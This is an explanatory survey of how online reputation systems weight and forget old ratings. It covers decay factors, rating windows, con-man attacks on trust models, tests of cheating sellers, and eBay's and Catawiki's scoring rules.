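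In the model, faster forgetting is always better if all items have the same value. Fan and colleagues then simulated sellers whose items varied in value, so that a seller could build a score on cheap items and cheat on an expensive one. Very fast forgetting did worse in these simulations because a seller who had cheated could rebuild the score quickly. With 100 sales and item values spread evenly over a range, decay factors of 0.59 to 0.65 led to the least cheating. When a few items were much more valuable than the rest, the best factors were around 0.5, and cheating became more common as values varied more.

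They reduced cheating further by using two decay factors, a high one after an honest sale and a low one after a dishonest one. A single lie then lowers a seller's reputation sharply, and recovery is slow. In a simulation of 20 sales, the best factors were 0.85 after honest sales and 0.3 to 0.45 after dishonest ones. With these, sellers cheated fewer than 1.2 times on average, including the final sale, where cheating is always profitable.

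For a seller with a perfect score, the two rules compare as follows:

| Decay factor | Score after one lie | Honest sales needed to exceed 0.9 again |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 throughout | 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.85 after honest sales, 0.4 after lies | −0.2 | 16 |

At the score of −0.2, the model's pricing rule implies a negative price, so a real seller would have no customers from whom to earn better ratings and an obvious reason to open a new account. The simulation assumes that every rating is accurate. With a factor of 0.4 after bad ratings, one mistaken or malicious buyer could damage a seller's score as much as a real lie by the seller would.

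Fan and colleagues also tested a run of 20 sales in which one item was worth much more than the others. Sellers were more likely to cheat on this item if it came fourth than if it came tenth, because they had more time afterwards to rebuild their scores. They were most likely to cheat if it came sixteenth, when a good score was of little use for the few sales left. Adding a penalty in proportion to the item's extra value greatly reduced this cheating, so a bad rating for an expensive item may need to count for more than an equally recent one for a cheap item.

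### Severe punishment or long punishment

With a window of T ratings, a bad rating counts toward the average for T sales, but a larger T means it lowers the average less. If price is proportional to score, as in the example above, one lie costs 2/T dollars on each of the next T sales, which totals $2 before discounting for any window length. Discounting makes later losses count for less, so a shorter window always deters cheating better.

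The result changes if buyers react to any bad rating, however little weight it carries. The next table also shows how much one lie costs a seller with a perfect record if buyers pay $0.50 less whenever the window contains a bad rating.

| Window | Proportional price, δ = 0.9 | Proportional price, δ = 0.99 | Fixed $0.50 cut, δ = 0.9 | Fixed $0.50 cut, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ratings | $1.47 | $1.94 | $1.84 | $2.43 |
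| 20 ratings | $0.79 | $1.80 | $3.95 | $9.01 |
| 100 ratings | $0.18 | $1.26 | $4.50 | $31.38 |

With proportional prices, lengthening the window from 5 to 100 ratings removes most of the deterrent for the impatient seller but only about a third of it for the patient one. With a fixed cut, a longer window deters both sellers more, and the effect is far larger for the patient one. But a fixed cut gives a seller who has just lied little reason to stop, because a second lie right away extends the punishment by only one sale. With a window of 20 and δ = 0.9, that extra sale costs the seller $0.06, less than the $0.20 the lie saves.

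Aperjis and Johari (2010), in *Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces*, study how to choose the window of recent ratings that make up a seller's score. In their model, a seller can lie for higher payments now or be honest for a better score and higher payments later. They find that longer windows tend to make patient sellers more truthful, because these sellers care about a penalty that lasts, but tend to make high-quality sellers less truthful. A plausible reason for the second effect is that sellers with mostly good items have little need to lie, so their good ratings fill a long window and dilute the effect of an occasional lie. A marketplace may therefore need a shorter window to keep its high-quality sellers honest.

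Like Fan and colleagues, Aperjis and Johari assume that buyers respond to a given score in a fixed way. But what buyers can infer from a score depends on how sellers behave under the rule that produces it. If a marketplace shortened its window and sellers became more honest, buyers should pay more for the same score, which would change the sellers' incentives again.

Dellarocas (2003), in *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments*, models buyers who work out what the seller will do but see only the number of bad ratings among roughly the last N. Each new rating replaces a randomly chosen stored one, so the seller can't predict when an old rating will disappear and exploit the timing. Ratings are noisy because an item can turn out badly even when the seller made an effort.

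In the best equilibrium, the seller always makes an effort while the record has no bad ratings, and does so less often as bad ratings accumulate. Buyers expect this and bid less for a seller with a worse record. One example has a very patient seller (δ = 0.999) whose items turn out bad 10% of the time with effort and always without it. A good item is worth 1.5 times the cost of the effort.

If buyers see only the latest rating, a bad one lowers the chance of effort on the next sale from 100% to 18%. With N = 30, it lowers the chance by only about 3 percentage points, but the rating stays on the record for 30 sales on average. Either way, the bad rating costs the seller a total of 1.11 times the cost of the effort, just enough to make effort worthwhile. This explains why Dellarocas finds that the best achievable outcome doesn't depend on N, while N matters so much when the price response is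 fixed.

The result holds only if honest sales are profitable enough. The value of a good item, divided by the cost of effort, must exceed

(δ + N(1−δ)) / (δ(β−α)²)

where α is the chance of a bad outcome with effort and β the chance without it. For the patient seller, this minimum is 1.24 with N = 1 and 1.27 with N = 30. For a seller with δ = 0.9, it rises from 1.4 to 5.3, so a long memory still works badly for impatient sellers.

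Even in the best case, noise reduces sellers' profits, because honest sellers sometimes get bad ratings and buyers must punish them anyway. In the example, the seller loses about a third of the profit it could earn if buyers simply trusted it to make an effort. Dellarocas proves that publishing a longer or more detailed rating history can't recover this loss.

Short records have an advantage when sellers can re-enter under a new identity. A marketplace can remove the incentive to do so by giving every newcomer the worst possible record. A newcomer then has one bad rating to work off when N = 1 but thirty when N = 30, at thirty times the cost. The latest-rating rule is therefore strictly the most efficient in that setting.

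### Holding ratings back

A marketplace can reduce the harm from noise in ratings by publishing them in batches. Dellarocas (2006), in *How Often Should Reputation Mechanisms Update a Trader's Reputation Profile?*, shows that updating a profile every k sales, with a summary of the latest k ratings, can produce more cooperation than publishing each rating immediately, but only if ratings are noisy and honest sales are profitable enough.

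To see why, take the previous example, where the chance of a bad outcome is 10% with effort and 100% without it, and ignore discounting. Let c be the cost of effort. If buyers judge each rating separately, a seller must lose 1.11c for each bad rating to make effort worthwhile. An honest seller loses this amount on 10% of sales, an average of 0.11c per sale.

Suppose the marketplace instead publishes ratings in pairs, and buyers punish only when both are bad. An honest seller gets two bad ratings 1% of the time, and a seller who skips effort on one of the two sales gets them 10% of the time. The penalty must therefore be 11.1c to offset the saving of c. The honest seller loses an average of 0.11c per pair, or 0.056c per sale, half as much as before.

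The penalty is ten times larger, so the seller needs enough future profit to lose. The seller also must not learn the first rating before making the second sale, because after a good first rating, two bad ones are impossible and the seller would have no reason to make an effort on the second sale.

Batching also gives a dishonest seller more time before anyone finds out. According to the Robert H. Smith School of Business, the best interval balances this delay against the unfair punishment of honest sellers, and in several real-life settings it is longer than one transaction. This is consistent with Dellarocas's earlier result, which covers marketplaces that publish ratings as they arrive.

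### The rating that maximises effort

Hörner and Lambert (*Motivational Ratings*, 2020) ask which rating would make an agent work hardest if the designer could weight past performance in any way. Their agent is a worker, such as a teacher or a surgeon. Nobody, including the worker, knows the worker's exact ability. Output depends on ability, effort and noise, and employers pay a wage equal to the output they expect. The worker puts in effort in order to look more able and earn more later.

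Their introductory example shows that the incentive to work can fade even when employers interpret the record correctly. If ability is constant and employers see all past output, they weight each period equally. With δ = 0.9 and ability as variable as the noise, the effort of a worker with a long career ahead falls from 53% of the efficient level in the tenth period to 10% in the eighty-first. The formula is almost the same as the one for the lifetime average in Fan and colleagues' model, so the decline doesn't depend on buyers responding in a fixed way.

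In the main model, ability drifts and tends to return to its average, and time runs continuously. A rater observes the worker's output and publishes a single number. The rating that maximises effort gives output of age a the weight

e^(−κa) + [√ρ(1−√ρ)/(κ−√ρ)] × e^(−ρa)

The first term is the rater's best estimate of current ability, in which the weight on old output decays at rate κ. This rate is higher when ability drifts more relative to the noise. The second term serves only to motivate the worker, and its weights decay at ρ, the worker's own discount rate. A patient worker has a low ρ and responds to a rating that reflects effort for a long time, while an impatient one needs a rating that reacts quickly.

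The next table uses κ = 4 and shows each output's weight relative to the weight of the newest output. In one unit of time, the gap between a worker's ability and the average is expected to shrink by 63%.

| Age of output | Ability estimate alone | Patient worker (ρ = 0.25) | Impatient worker (ρ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.185 | 0.024 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.069 | −0.022 |
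| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.041 | −0.002 |

With negative weights, good work in the past lowers the impatient worker's rating today. This happens whenever ρ is between 1 and κ². Old output still reflects ability, but an impatient worker's past effort hardly depended on what the rating would be today. Subtracting old output therefore removes some of ability's influence on the rating and makes it more sensitive to recent effort. Employers know how the rater computes the rating, so they allow for this when they set wages. Hörner and Lambert compare the negative weights to judging managers against their own results from the previous year.

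More effort is not always the main benefit of such a complicated rule. If the cost of effort is half the square of effort, the paper's formulas give the following effort levels for κ = 4, as a share of the efficient level.

| Rating published | Patient worker (ρ = 0.25) | Impatient worker (ρ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Best window | 67% | 43% |
| Rater's estimate of ability | 71% | 43% |
| Best exponential decay | 74% | 46% |
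| Best possible rating | 79% | 46% |

The best exponential decay always produces more effort than any window, and for many parameters it also informs employers better. For the impatient worker, it does almost as well as the best possible rating and never lowers a score because of good work. The best decay rate is κ√ρ, so a designer who wants to motivate a patient worker should let output fade more slowly than is best for estimating ability. In Fan and colleagues' constant-value model, faster forgetting is always better because buyers don't consider how informative a score is. Hörner and Lambert's employers do consider this, so they give little weight to a rating that mostly reflects recent luck.

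Hörner and Lambert state that their analysis does not address rankings, which compare alternatives. In their model, a worker's pay depends only on their own rating. On a marketplace where the top-ranked seller gets most of the sales, a seller far behind or far ahead might gain nothing from a slightly better score, so the rating rule that maximises effort could be quite different.

### Fading reputations and short records

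In other models, a few sellers may be honest by nature. An opportunistic seller can then profit by behaving like one of them, because buyers pay more if they think the seller might be honest. In 2004 the economists Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson showed that an opportunistic seller can't keep up this reputation forever if ratings are noisy and buyers see all of them.

A seller with a strong reputation has less reason to protect it. Suppose buyers are 99.9% sure that a seller is honest by nature, and a cheat is ten times as likely as an honest seller to get a bad rating. One bad rating lowers their confidence only to 99.0%, so the seller can cheat now and then with little harm to its reputation. But over a long enough record, buyers can tell from the extra bad ratings what kind of seller it is.

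A limited record lets an opportunistic seller rebuild its reputation after cheating. Liu and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Limited records and reputation bubbles*, study a market in which each new buyer sees only the seller's last few periods. Buyers who can still see a past act of cheating know that the seller is opportunistic, yet they trust it more and more as its record gets cleaner. They expect it to behave until its record is spotless and worth exploiting. The losers are later buyers, who see only good conduct and can't tell the seller from an honest one. Liu and Skrzypacz call these episodes "reputation bubbles".

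In Fan and colleagues' model, a seller never goes through this cycle when all items have the same value. The price rises in proportion to the score, so a good rating is worth the same whether the seller's record is poor or excellent. In Liu and Skrzypacz's market, the value of another good period depends on how close the seller is to a clean record. Short memory gives a seller a reason to rebuild its reputation and an opportunity to exploit it afterwards.

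A more carefully designed rating may avoid both permanent decline and these cycles. Hörner and Lambert describe a 2011 model by Ekmekci in which a system converts past signals into one of a finite number of ratings, which buyers see. If there is some chance that the seller is committed to good behaviour, one such system gives the seller nearly the profit it could earn by making a binding promise, whatever has happened before. Buyers never see enough of the history to be sure what kind of seller they face, so the seller always has a reputation worth protecting. Ekmekci proves that a suitable system exists, but not that a standard window or decay factor would work.

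Ekmekci finds that hiding information can't improve the outcome if there is no chance that the seller is committed. Dellarocas's model also has no committed sellers, but batching ratings does improve the outcome there. The results probably differ because Ekmekci's seller knows its ratings, and batching loses its advantage if the seller can see how the current batch is going.

The models so far mostly treat good and bad ratings of the same age alike. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo (2021), in *Memory and Markets*, argue that bad ratings should last longer. In their main model, sellers do not choose how much effort to make. A seller's quality changes at random between good and bad, and buyers need to keep trying sellers to discover who is good now.

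Suppose a good item is worth $2, a bad one is worth nothing, and either costs the seller $1 to make. If 40% of sellers are good at any time, an item from a random seller is worth $0.80 on average, less than it costs to make. After a bad rating, a seller's chance of being good rises back toward 40% but never passes it, so if ratings last forever, nobody buys from that seller again. Every seller eventually turns bad and gets such a rating, so the market shuts down, even though many of the excluded sellers have become good again.

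Deleting old bad ratings lets sellers who had them return to the market, but the marketplace must not delete them too soon. Buyers can't tell returning sellers from others with no record, so this group as a whole must be good enough to cover its costs. If sellers make an average of five sales between random changes in quality and the marketplace keeps no good ratings, bad ratings must last at least a tenth of the average time between changes. When average quality is low, good ratings should disappear quickly, because they distinguish the best sellers and make buyers less willing to try the rest.

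Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo note that Elul and Gottardi recommend nearly the opposite for credit records, which is to forget defaults and keep successful repayments forever. Elul and Gottardi study how a record affects borrowers' effort, and forgetting a default can give a borrower a reason to try again. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo focus instead on how buyers learn about sellers whose quality changes. They extend their model to sellers who can improve their quality through effort, and find that the same policies still work but under a narrower range of conditions.

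## Can an agent misbehave and then win its rank back with recent good conduct?

Under most of the models described so far, an agent can do this, and it can repeat the trick indefinitely.

*Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems*, by Salehi-Abari and White, illustrates the problem with a flour mill manager, Bob, who delivers 50 kg of good flour a day to a baker, Carol. After ten good deliveries, Carol doubles her order, and Bob sends 100 kg of poor flour at the usual price. Carol goes back to ordering 50 kg, Bob delivers good flour for another ten days, and the cycle starts again. One delivery in eleven is bad, but because it is twice the usual size, a sixth of Carol's flour is bad.

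Salehi-Abari and White call this the con-man attack. In their follow-up, *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents* (2010), the con-man times its cheating better. It behaves well until its trust value reaches a threshold Tc, cheats once, and then behaves well until it is back at Tc. The threshold can be the lowest score a buyer accepts, or the score of a rival that the con-man needs to overtake.

### How many good acts repair one bad one

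Suppose a good act earns a rating of +1 and a bad act −1. If all ratings count equally, a bad act leaves the total 2 points lower than a good one would have. A score of Tc allows an average shortfall of 1 − Tc per dealing, so it takes 2/(1 − Tc) dealings, including the bad one, to absorb the damage. The rest must be good:

good acts needed = (1 + Tc) / (1 − Tc)

Salehi-Abari and White prove that under ReGreT's example rule, which weights ratings by their timestamps, a con-man never needs more than nine good acts to recover when the threshold Tc is 0.8. It needs seven after only ten past dealings, because the newest ratings then have much more weight than the oldest, and nine after a hundred. The limit rises to 19 at a threshold of 0.9 and to 39 at 0.95.

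For FIRE, which uses exponential decay, they derive

good acts needed = λ × ln((Tc + 1 − 2e^(1/λ)) / (Tc − 1)) − 1

where λ is FIRE's decay constant, measured here in dealings. The next table applies the formula at Tc = 0.8 and adds the score just after the bad act.

| λ | Half-life, in ratings | Score after one bad act | Good acts needed | Bad acts the con-man can afford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 | 0.40 | 4.38 | 1 in 6 |
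| 8 | 5.5 | 0.59 | 5.77 | 1 in 7 |
| 16 | 11.1 | 0.69 | 6.96 | 1 in 8 |
| 32 | 22.2 | 0.74 | 7.82 | 1 in 9 |
| No decay | – | Just under 0.80 | 9 | 1 in 10 |

Faster forgetting makes an agent's score drop further after misbehavior but lets it recover with fewer good acts. Each good act multiplies the gap between the agent's score and a perfect 1 by the decay factor, which removes 22% of the gap at λ = 4 and 3% at λ = 32.

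The last row is the limit of FIRE's formula as λ grows. When λ is large, e^(1/λ) is close to 1 + 1/λ, so the expression inside the logarithm is close to 1 + 2/(λ(1 − Tc)). Its logarithm multiplied by λ approaches 2/(1 − Tc), which is 10 here, and subtracting 1 leaves nine.

The table also shows that a con-man can rank as high as an honest agent. An honest agent that succeeds in 90% of its dealings averages 0.8 on this scale. At λ = 4, a con-man that cheats in every sixth dealing succeeds only 83% of the time, yet it reaches at least 0.8 just before each cheat. Anyone who compares the two at that moment may well pick the con-man.

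Without forgetting, the beta reputation system requires Tc/(1 − Tc) good acts to regain a threshold score of Tc, which is only four at a threshold of 0.8. But its scores run from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1, so 0.8 on the wider scale corresponds to 0.9 in the beta system, which again takes nine good acts to regain.

Salehi-Abari and White rate ReGreT and the beta system as more vulnerable than FIRE, because a con-man can attack them without knowing their settings, whereas FIRE's formula contains the setting λ. In practice this hardly protects FIRE, because a con-man needs fewer than nine good acts whatever the value of λ, and so can always get back to 0.8 by performing nine.

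### What the formulas leave out

The formulas assume that the victim keeps dealing with the con-man even when the con-man's score is low. In the simulations, the victim copies the con-man's last move and never uses the trust value to decide whether to continue. A buyer who refused to deal with anyone below 0.8 would end the attack after the first bad act, because the con-man could not perform the good acts needed to rebuild its score. The attack therefore works only if other buyers accept lower scores, or if a low score is enough for small purchases.

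The analysis also leaves out prices. In the example from Tadelis, an honest sale earns a seller $10 and a fraudulent one $15. If buyers don't react to the seller's score, cheating on every sixth sale earns an average of $10.83 per sale, and cheating on every tenth earns $10.50. But if the price follows the score, the score's deeper fall offsets its quicker recovery. In Fan and colleagues' model, one lie costs the seller the same total amount whatever the decay factor, before discounting for time. Quick recovery therefore helps a con-man most when buyers use a cut-off and treat all scores above it alike.

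The formulas also cover only one evaluator's own experience, without reports from others or mistaken ratings. *A Mathematical Analysis of Computational Trust Models*, by Salehi-Abari and White, gives the full proofs and flags one simplification for further study. It sets the score before each bad act to exactly Tc, although a whole number of good acts usually takes it a little higher. This makes little difference to the result, because a con-man that starts higher needs fewer good acts to get back to Tc.

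### Making each recovery slower

In the flour mill story, a second baker, Alice, handles Bob differently. After his first bad delivery she cuts her order to 40 kg, and she requires twice as many good deliveries before she will raise it. She cuts it again after each new offence and cancels the contract after five cycles.

Salehi-Abari and White turned this into a rule called AER. It builds on a trust model that Yu and Singh published in 2000, which has a gain rate a and a loss rate b. For an agent with a high trust value, each good act closes a fraction a of the gap between its trust value and 1, and each bad act divides the gap by 1 − b. Recovery from one bad act takes ln(1 − b)/ln(1 − a) good acts, regardless of the threshold. In the original model both rates are fixed, so the price of an offence never changes. AER updates them at each bad act:

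a ← a × (1 − b)

b ← b + g × (1 − b)

The constant g sets how quickly the loss rate grows. The table uses one setting from their simulations, with a = 0.1, b = 0.2 and g = 0.1 at the start, and rounds up the number of good acts.

| Offence | Gain rate | Loss rate | Good acts needed, AER | Good acts needed, fixed rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.080 | 0.28 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.058 | 0.35 | 8 | 3 |
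| 3 | 0.037 | 0.42 | 15 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.48 | 30 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.011 | 0.53 | 66 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.005 | 0.57 | 159 | 3 |

Salehi-Abari and White prove that this number always rises from one offence to the next, so no fixed cycle can exploit AER forever. They still describe the rule as forgiving because the number is always finite.

However, AER counts offences over an agent's whole life, so it penalises long service as well as bad faith. Suppose 2% of an honest agent's ratings are bad because of accidents or raters' mistakes. After about 300 dealings, it has six bad ratings and needs 159 good acts to recover from the latest. The next bad rating arrives after about 50 dealings, so the agent's score falls even though its conduct has not changed. The 2009 version is milder because good conduct gradually restores the gain rate, though more slowly for agents with more offences. The loss rate never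 comes back down.

A con-man can also escape AER by opening a new account. With the settings in the table, a newcomer starts at 0 and needs 16 good acts to reach 0.8. From the fourth offence onward, starting over takes fewer good acts than repairing the old account.

### Giving bad acts more weight or a longer life

A simpler remedy is to count a bad act more heavily than a good one. In an average of +1 and −1 ratings, giving bad ratings ten times the weight raises the number of good acts needed to make up for one bad act at Tc = 0.8 from 9 to 90. But that number is the same after every offence, so a patient con-man can keep cheating and recovering. Salehi-Abari and White tested Yu and Singh's model with the same ten-to-one ratio, using a loss rate of 0.5 and a gain rate of 0.05. Con-men that cheated after every 20, 30 or 40 good acts still ended up looking trustworthy.

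In that model the penalty is also smallest for the most trusted agents. At a loss rate of 0.5, a bad act doubles the gap between the trust value and 1. An agent at 0.8 drops to 0.6, but one at 0.99 drops only to 0.98.

Heavier weights for bad acts also penalize agents that fail honestly. If a bad act counts ten times as much as a good one, an agent that fails 5% of the time scores 0.31 instead of 0.90, and no agent that fails more than about 1% of the time can stay above 0.8. The score also no longer estimates how often the agent succeeds.

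Letting good ratings fade faster than bad ones has a similar effect, but spreads it over time. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and each new rating multiplies the weight of past successes by 0.9 and that of past failures by 0.98. A single failure lowers a long perfect record to 0.90, just as it would if both faded at 0.9. The agent then needs 79 successes in a row to get back to 0.98, instead of 16. The drawback is that an agent that consistently succeeds 95% of the time scores only about 0.79.

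Fan and colleagues' pair of decay factors works on the same principle, and it is also hard on agents that receive mistaken ratings.

### Using the lower of two averages

An average over a short period of ratings drops quickly after bad conduct, while an average over a long period is hard to raise again. A system can compute both and publish the lower, as some peer-to-peer designs do in various forms.

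If the con-man from the table is scored with both a short average, using FIRE's weights at λ = 4, and a lifetime average, a bad act drops the short average to 0.40, and the published score drops with it. Five good acts bring the short average back to 0.8, but it takes nine to do the same for the lifetime average. The con-man's score therefore falls as far as it would under fast forgetting and recovers as slowly as it would under a lifetime average. The con-man also can't rely on a long good history, because the short average drops within a few dealings if its conduct worsens.

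The rule still requires no more than nine good acts to make up for misbehavior, and it systematically underrates honest agents. If an agent has a constant 90% success rate, its short average at r = 0.9 moves above and below 0.9 by chance. The published score includes only the downward moves, so it averages about 0.87.

Reformed agents fare much worse. Suppose an agent fails in half of its first 200 dealings and then never fails again. A time-weighted average with r = 0.9 reaches 0.9 after 16 successes, but the lifetime average takes 800, and so does the lower of the two averages. A long-term average that gradually gives old ratings less weight would shorten the wait, but it would also make recovery somewhat easier for a con-man.

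### Weighting by transaction value

Bob cheats on his largest delivery, and an online seller can do the same by building a good record on cheap items and then failing to ship an expensive one. Suppose a seller makes 50 honest sales at $10 each, then takes $1,000 for an item and never ships it. If every sale counts equally, 98% of the seller's record is still good. If sales are weighted by price, only 33% is good, and the seller needs another 1,850 honest $10 sales to reach 95%.

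Value weights lose most of this protection if older ratings also decay with each new one. At r = 0.9, 50 more $10 sales raise the score to 95%, because each small sale cuts the weight of the large fraud by a tenth. To prevent this, the weights have to fade with elapsed time or value traded instead of with each sale.

A value-weighted score also gives the first victim no warning, since the seller's record is perfect until the fraud. Basic Trunits, a system by Kerr and Cohen, addresses this by limiting what a seller can offer. A seller holds units of trust and must set some aside for each sale, in proportion to the sale's value, until the buyer reports back. The seller gains units if the sale was honest and loses the ones set aside if it was not. A seller with a record of $10 sales may therefore have too few units for a $1,000 sale.

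The drawback is that honest sellers of cheap goods cannot easily move on to expensive ones. A seller with steady business also accumulates more units than it needs, and can cheat with the surplus without affecting its normal trade. Kerr and Cohen call this problem "surplus trust".

### Permanent flags

For grave acts, an operator can permanently mark or ban the agent instead of averaging its ratings. *Reputation Dynamics and Convergence* (Hazard and Singh, 2009) mentions permanent bans as one way to discourage cheating. Later good conduct does not undo a ban, so the con-man attack fails at the first offence.

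A ban also makes every error permanent. Hazard and Singh give the examples of a carrier that loses a parcel and denies it, and a software fault that corrupts a rating. If each sale carries a 0.1% chance of a false fraud report, and each report leads to a permanent flag, 63% of honest sellers will be flagged after 1,000 sales. An operator therefore has to investigate before flagging, which is feasible for rare and serious acts but not for every complaint.

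### Tests against cheating sellers

In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) tested several cheating strategies in a simulated market of 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third followed the strategy under test. Sellers earned 25% of the price on an honest sale and all of it on a fraudulent one. Buyers learned whether a seller had cheated them only after 14 days. To give the reputation systems the best possible conditions, Kerr and Cohen had all buyers rate honestly and gave them access to one another's reports.

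The attackers used four strategies:

- Value imbalance: be honest on small sales and cheat on large ones, while keeping a minimum ratio of honest to dishonest sales.
- Reputation lag: be honest for 45 days, cheat for 15 while the bad ratings are still on their way, then open a new account.
- Re-entry: always cheat, and replace the account regularly.
- Proliferation: offer the same goods through many accounts at once, to crowd out other sellers.

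The table gives the average profit of a cheating seller as a percentage of an honest seller's, over the last 500 of 1,000 days.

| Reputation system | Random cheating | Value imbalance | Reputation lag | Re-entry | Proliferation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122% | 146% | 139% | 5,573% | 332% |
| Beta | 63% | 126% | 59% | 229% | 307% |
| TRAVOS | 58% | 225% | 74% | 310% | 318% |
| Yu and Singh | 82% | 200% | 270% | 263% | 492% |
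| Basic Trunits | 0% | 35% | 101% | 292% | 521% |

In Tran and Cohen's system, buyers learn only from their own purchases. TRAVOS uses the same mathematics as the beta system, but buyers ignore other people's reports once they have enough experience of their own. Kerr and Cohen think this is why TRAVOS did poorly against value imbalance, since buyers who ignored the reports missed the warnings in them. The Yu and Singh system discussed here came after the model behind AER.

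Random cheating, the usual test in the literature, was less profitable than honesty under every system except Tran and Cohen's. But value imbalance, the form of planned cheating closest to the con-man attack, was more profitable than honesty under every system except Basic Trunits, where a seller who commits a large fraud loses a proportionate share of its units.

In these tests, cheats earned more under all five systems from re-entry, which let them discard a bad record, than from value imbalance, which required them to maintain a good one. A rule that only made recovery harder would therefore not have affected their best option. Attackers could also use separate accounts to run every strategy except proliferation at once, without knowing which system they faced. Those who did earned between 2.9 and 68 times as much as honest sellers.

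Several features of the market favoured the cheats. Accounts were free, a fraud earned four times as much as an honest sale, and the re-entry sellers advertised every product, including those they could not supply. Kerr and Cohen also compared whole systems without varying how quickly old ratings lost weight, so the results don't show which decay factor resists attack best.

An agent that is leaving the market anyway does not need a new account. In *Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies*, Sirur and Muller (2022) studied cheating in the interval before bad reports spread and found it an effective way to exit.

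### Tests against a rational agent

Instead of listing attacks, Hazard and Singh let a rational agent search for the most profitable sequence of good and bad acts under each system. They judge the system by four criteria:

- Monotonicity: agents that are better to deal with should end up with better reputations.
- Accuracy: one interaction should move a wrong reputation most of the way to its final value.
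- Convergence: the reputation should settle down quickly instead of swinging.
- Unambiguity: the final value should not depend on what people believed at the start.

In their test, two agents take turns doing each other favours, and the agent under study decides each time whether a favour is worthwhile. The main measure of convergence is the slope of the agent's next reputation plotted against its current one, at the point where the two are equal. A slope of 0 means the reputation settles at once, and a slope of 0.9 means each interaction closes only a tenth of the gap to that point. If the slope is below −1, the agent overshoots in both directions, building up its reputation and then using it up, much as a con-man does.

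| System | Slope | Average error | Do more patient agents end up with better reputations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor model | Below 0.1 | 0.02 | Yes |
| SPORAS | About 0 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Beta | 0.9 | 0.45 | No, all end up alike |
| Probabilistic reciprocity | Never settles | 0.2 | Yes |

The rows for SPORAS and the beta system rest on the assumption that an agent's payoff is proportional to its reputation. Under the beta system, the rational agent then did no favours and let its reputation fall to the minimum. SPORAS, which discounts old ratings, did better in this case, but it failed to converge when a favour's benefit to the receiver was much larger than the giver's loss. Under probabilistic reciprocity, which keeps a running balance of favours given and received, agents repeatedly built up a balance and drew it down.

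The discount factor model did best. It estimates how much an agent values the future from that agent's behaviour, and agents using the model cooperate only with those that value the future enough. Impatient agents could not profitably pretend to be patient. The tests suited the model because its designers, who include Hazard, built it for situations where agents are tempted to cheat. The tests also covered mostly impatient agents, with discount factors up to 0.8 in the main runs, so the beta system might do better with sellers who expect to trade for years.

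Hazard and Singh also warn against lifetime records without any fading, so abolishing forgetting is not an easy answer to the con-man attack.

### The case for forgiveness

Some agents do reform, and their old bad ratings then hurt them and mislead buyers. Hazard and Singh describe how a bad score can also be self-fulfilling. In a competitive market with few sales and thin margins, a good seller with a low reputation may find that rebuilding it costs more than it earns, and so stop trying.

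Ratings alone often do not show whether a failure was honest or fraudulent. Salehi-Abari and White describe an eBay seller who ships 980 good microphones and 20 faulty ones every month. They treat this as a con, but a careful seller with a 2% defect rate would have the same record. Any rule that ruins the con-man's reputation would also ruin the careful seller's, unless buyers can tell whether the faults were deliberate.

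The strongest practical limit on punishment is that an agent can abandon its name. Researchers call this re-entry, the change of identities problem or whitewashing (Such, 2013, *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models*). *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses it with a game in which random pairs of players meet in each period. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything.

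When nobody can change names, one period of punishment is enough to keep everyone honest. Players cheat anyone who broke the rules in the previous period, and the offender regains good standing by cooperating while being cheated. Cheating therefore gains a player 1 immediately (a payoff of 2 instead of 1) and loses 2 in the next period (−1 instead of 1), so it brings no net gain if the player has at least an even chance of still being in the game.

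Punishing an offender fails if players can change their names freely, because the offender returns as a newcomer and everyone cooperates with it. Players could threaten to stop cooperating with everybody after a single offence, but one mistake would then end cooperation permanently. Friedman and Resnick prove that once mistakes are possible, no arrangement does substantially better than making newcomers accept bad treatment until they have earned a good name.

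No score can therefore punish an agent more than starting again would. If a newcomer needs 16 good acts to win buyers' trust and an offender needs 159 to regain it, most offenders will open new accounts. The operator then also loses the old record, which was later buyers' only warning. If regaining trust takes slightly less effort than starting again, the offender will keep its old name, and buyers can still see what it did.

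An operator can allow harsher punishment by making it less worthwhile to start again under a new identity. Giving every newcomer a low score does this, but it also penalises honest newcomers. An entry fee lets others trust newcomers from the start, though it keeps out people who would gain little from joining. Friedman and Resnick propose a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. A certificate provider gives each person a single pseudonym for each community, using encryption to hide who the person is. Offenders then cannot shed their records, and people with a stigmatised illness, for example, can still join a support group anonymously.

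Such identifiers make forgiveness more important, because an honest agent with a mistaken rating cannot start again either. It can only appeal to the operator or wait for the rating to lose weight.

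## How do online marketplaces treat old ratings?

Most marketplaces base scores only on ratings from a recent window, although buyers can often still read older ratings. These windows range from 60 days to three years, except at Uber, which uses a number of recent trips.

### Windows of a fixed length

eBay's positive feedback percentage covers the last twelve months. According to Web Retailer's *eBay Feedback*, a guide for sellers, it also leaves out neutral ratings and repeat purchases by the same buyer in the same week. The auction site Catawiki has a similar rule. In the example in Catawiki's *How is my feedback score calculated?*, a seller with 142 positive, 13 negative and 17 neutral ratings in the past year scores 142/155, or 91.6%. Sellers with fewer than five ratings get no score.

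eBay leaves ratings more than a year old out of a seller's positive feedback percentage but keeps them on the seller's profile, where buyers can easily miss them. In *How is the percentage positive feedback calculated?* (2014), a thread on eBay's Canadian forum, a buyer describes having trouble with a seller who had 100% positive feedback, and only afterwards finding several negative ratings from more than a year before. eBay's help page for buyers, *Seller ratings*, explains a score of 99.5% as the share of raters who had a positive experience, without mentioning the one-year limit.

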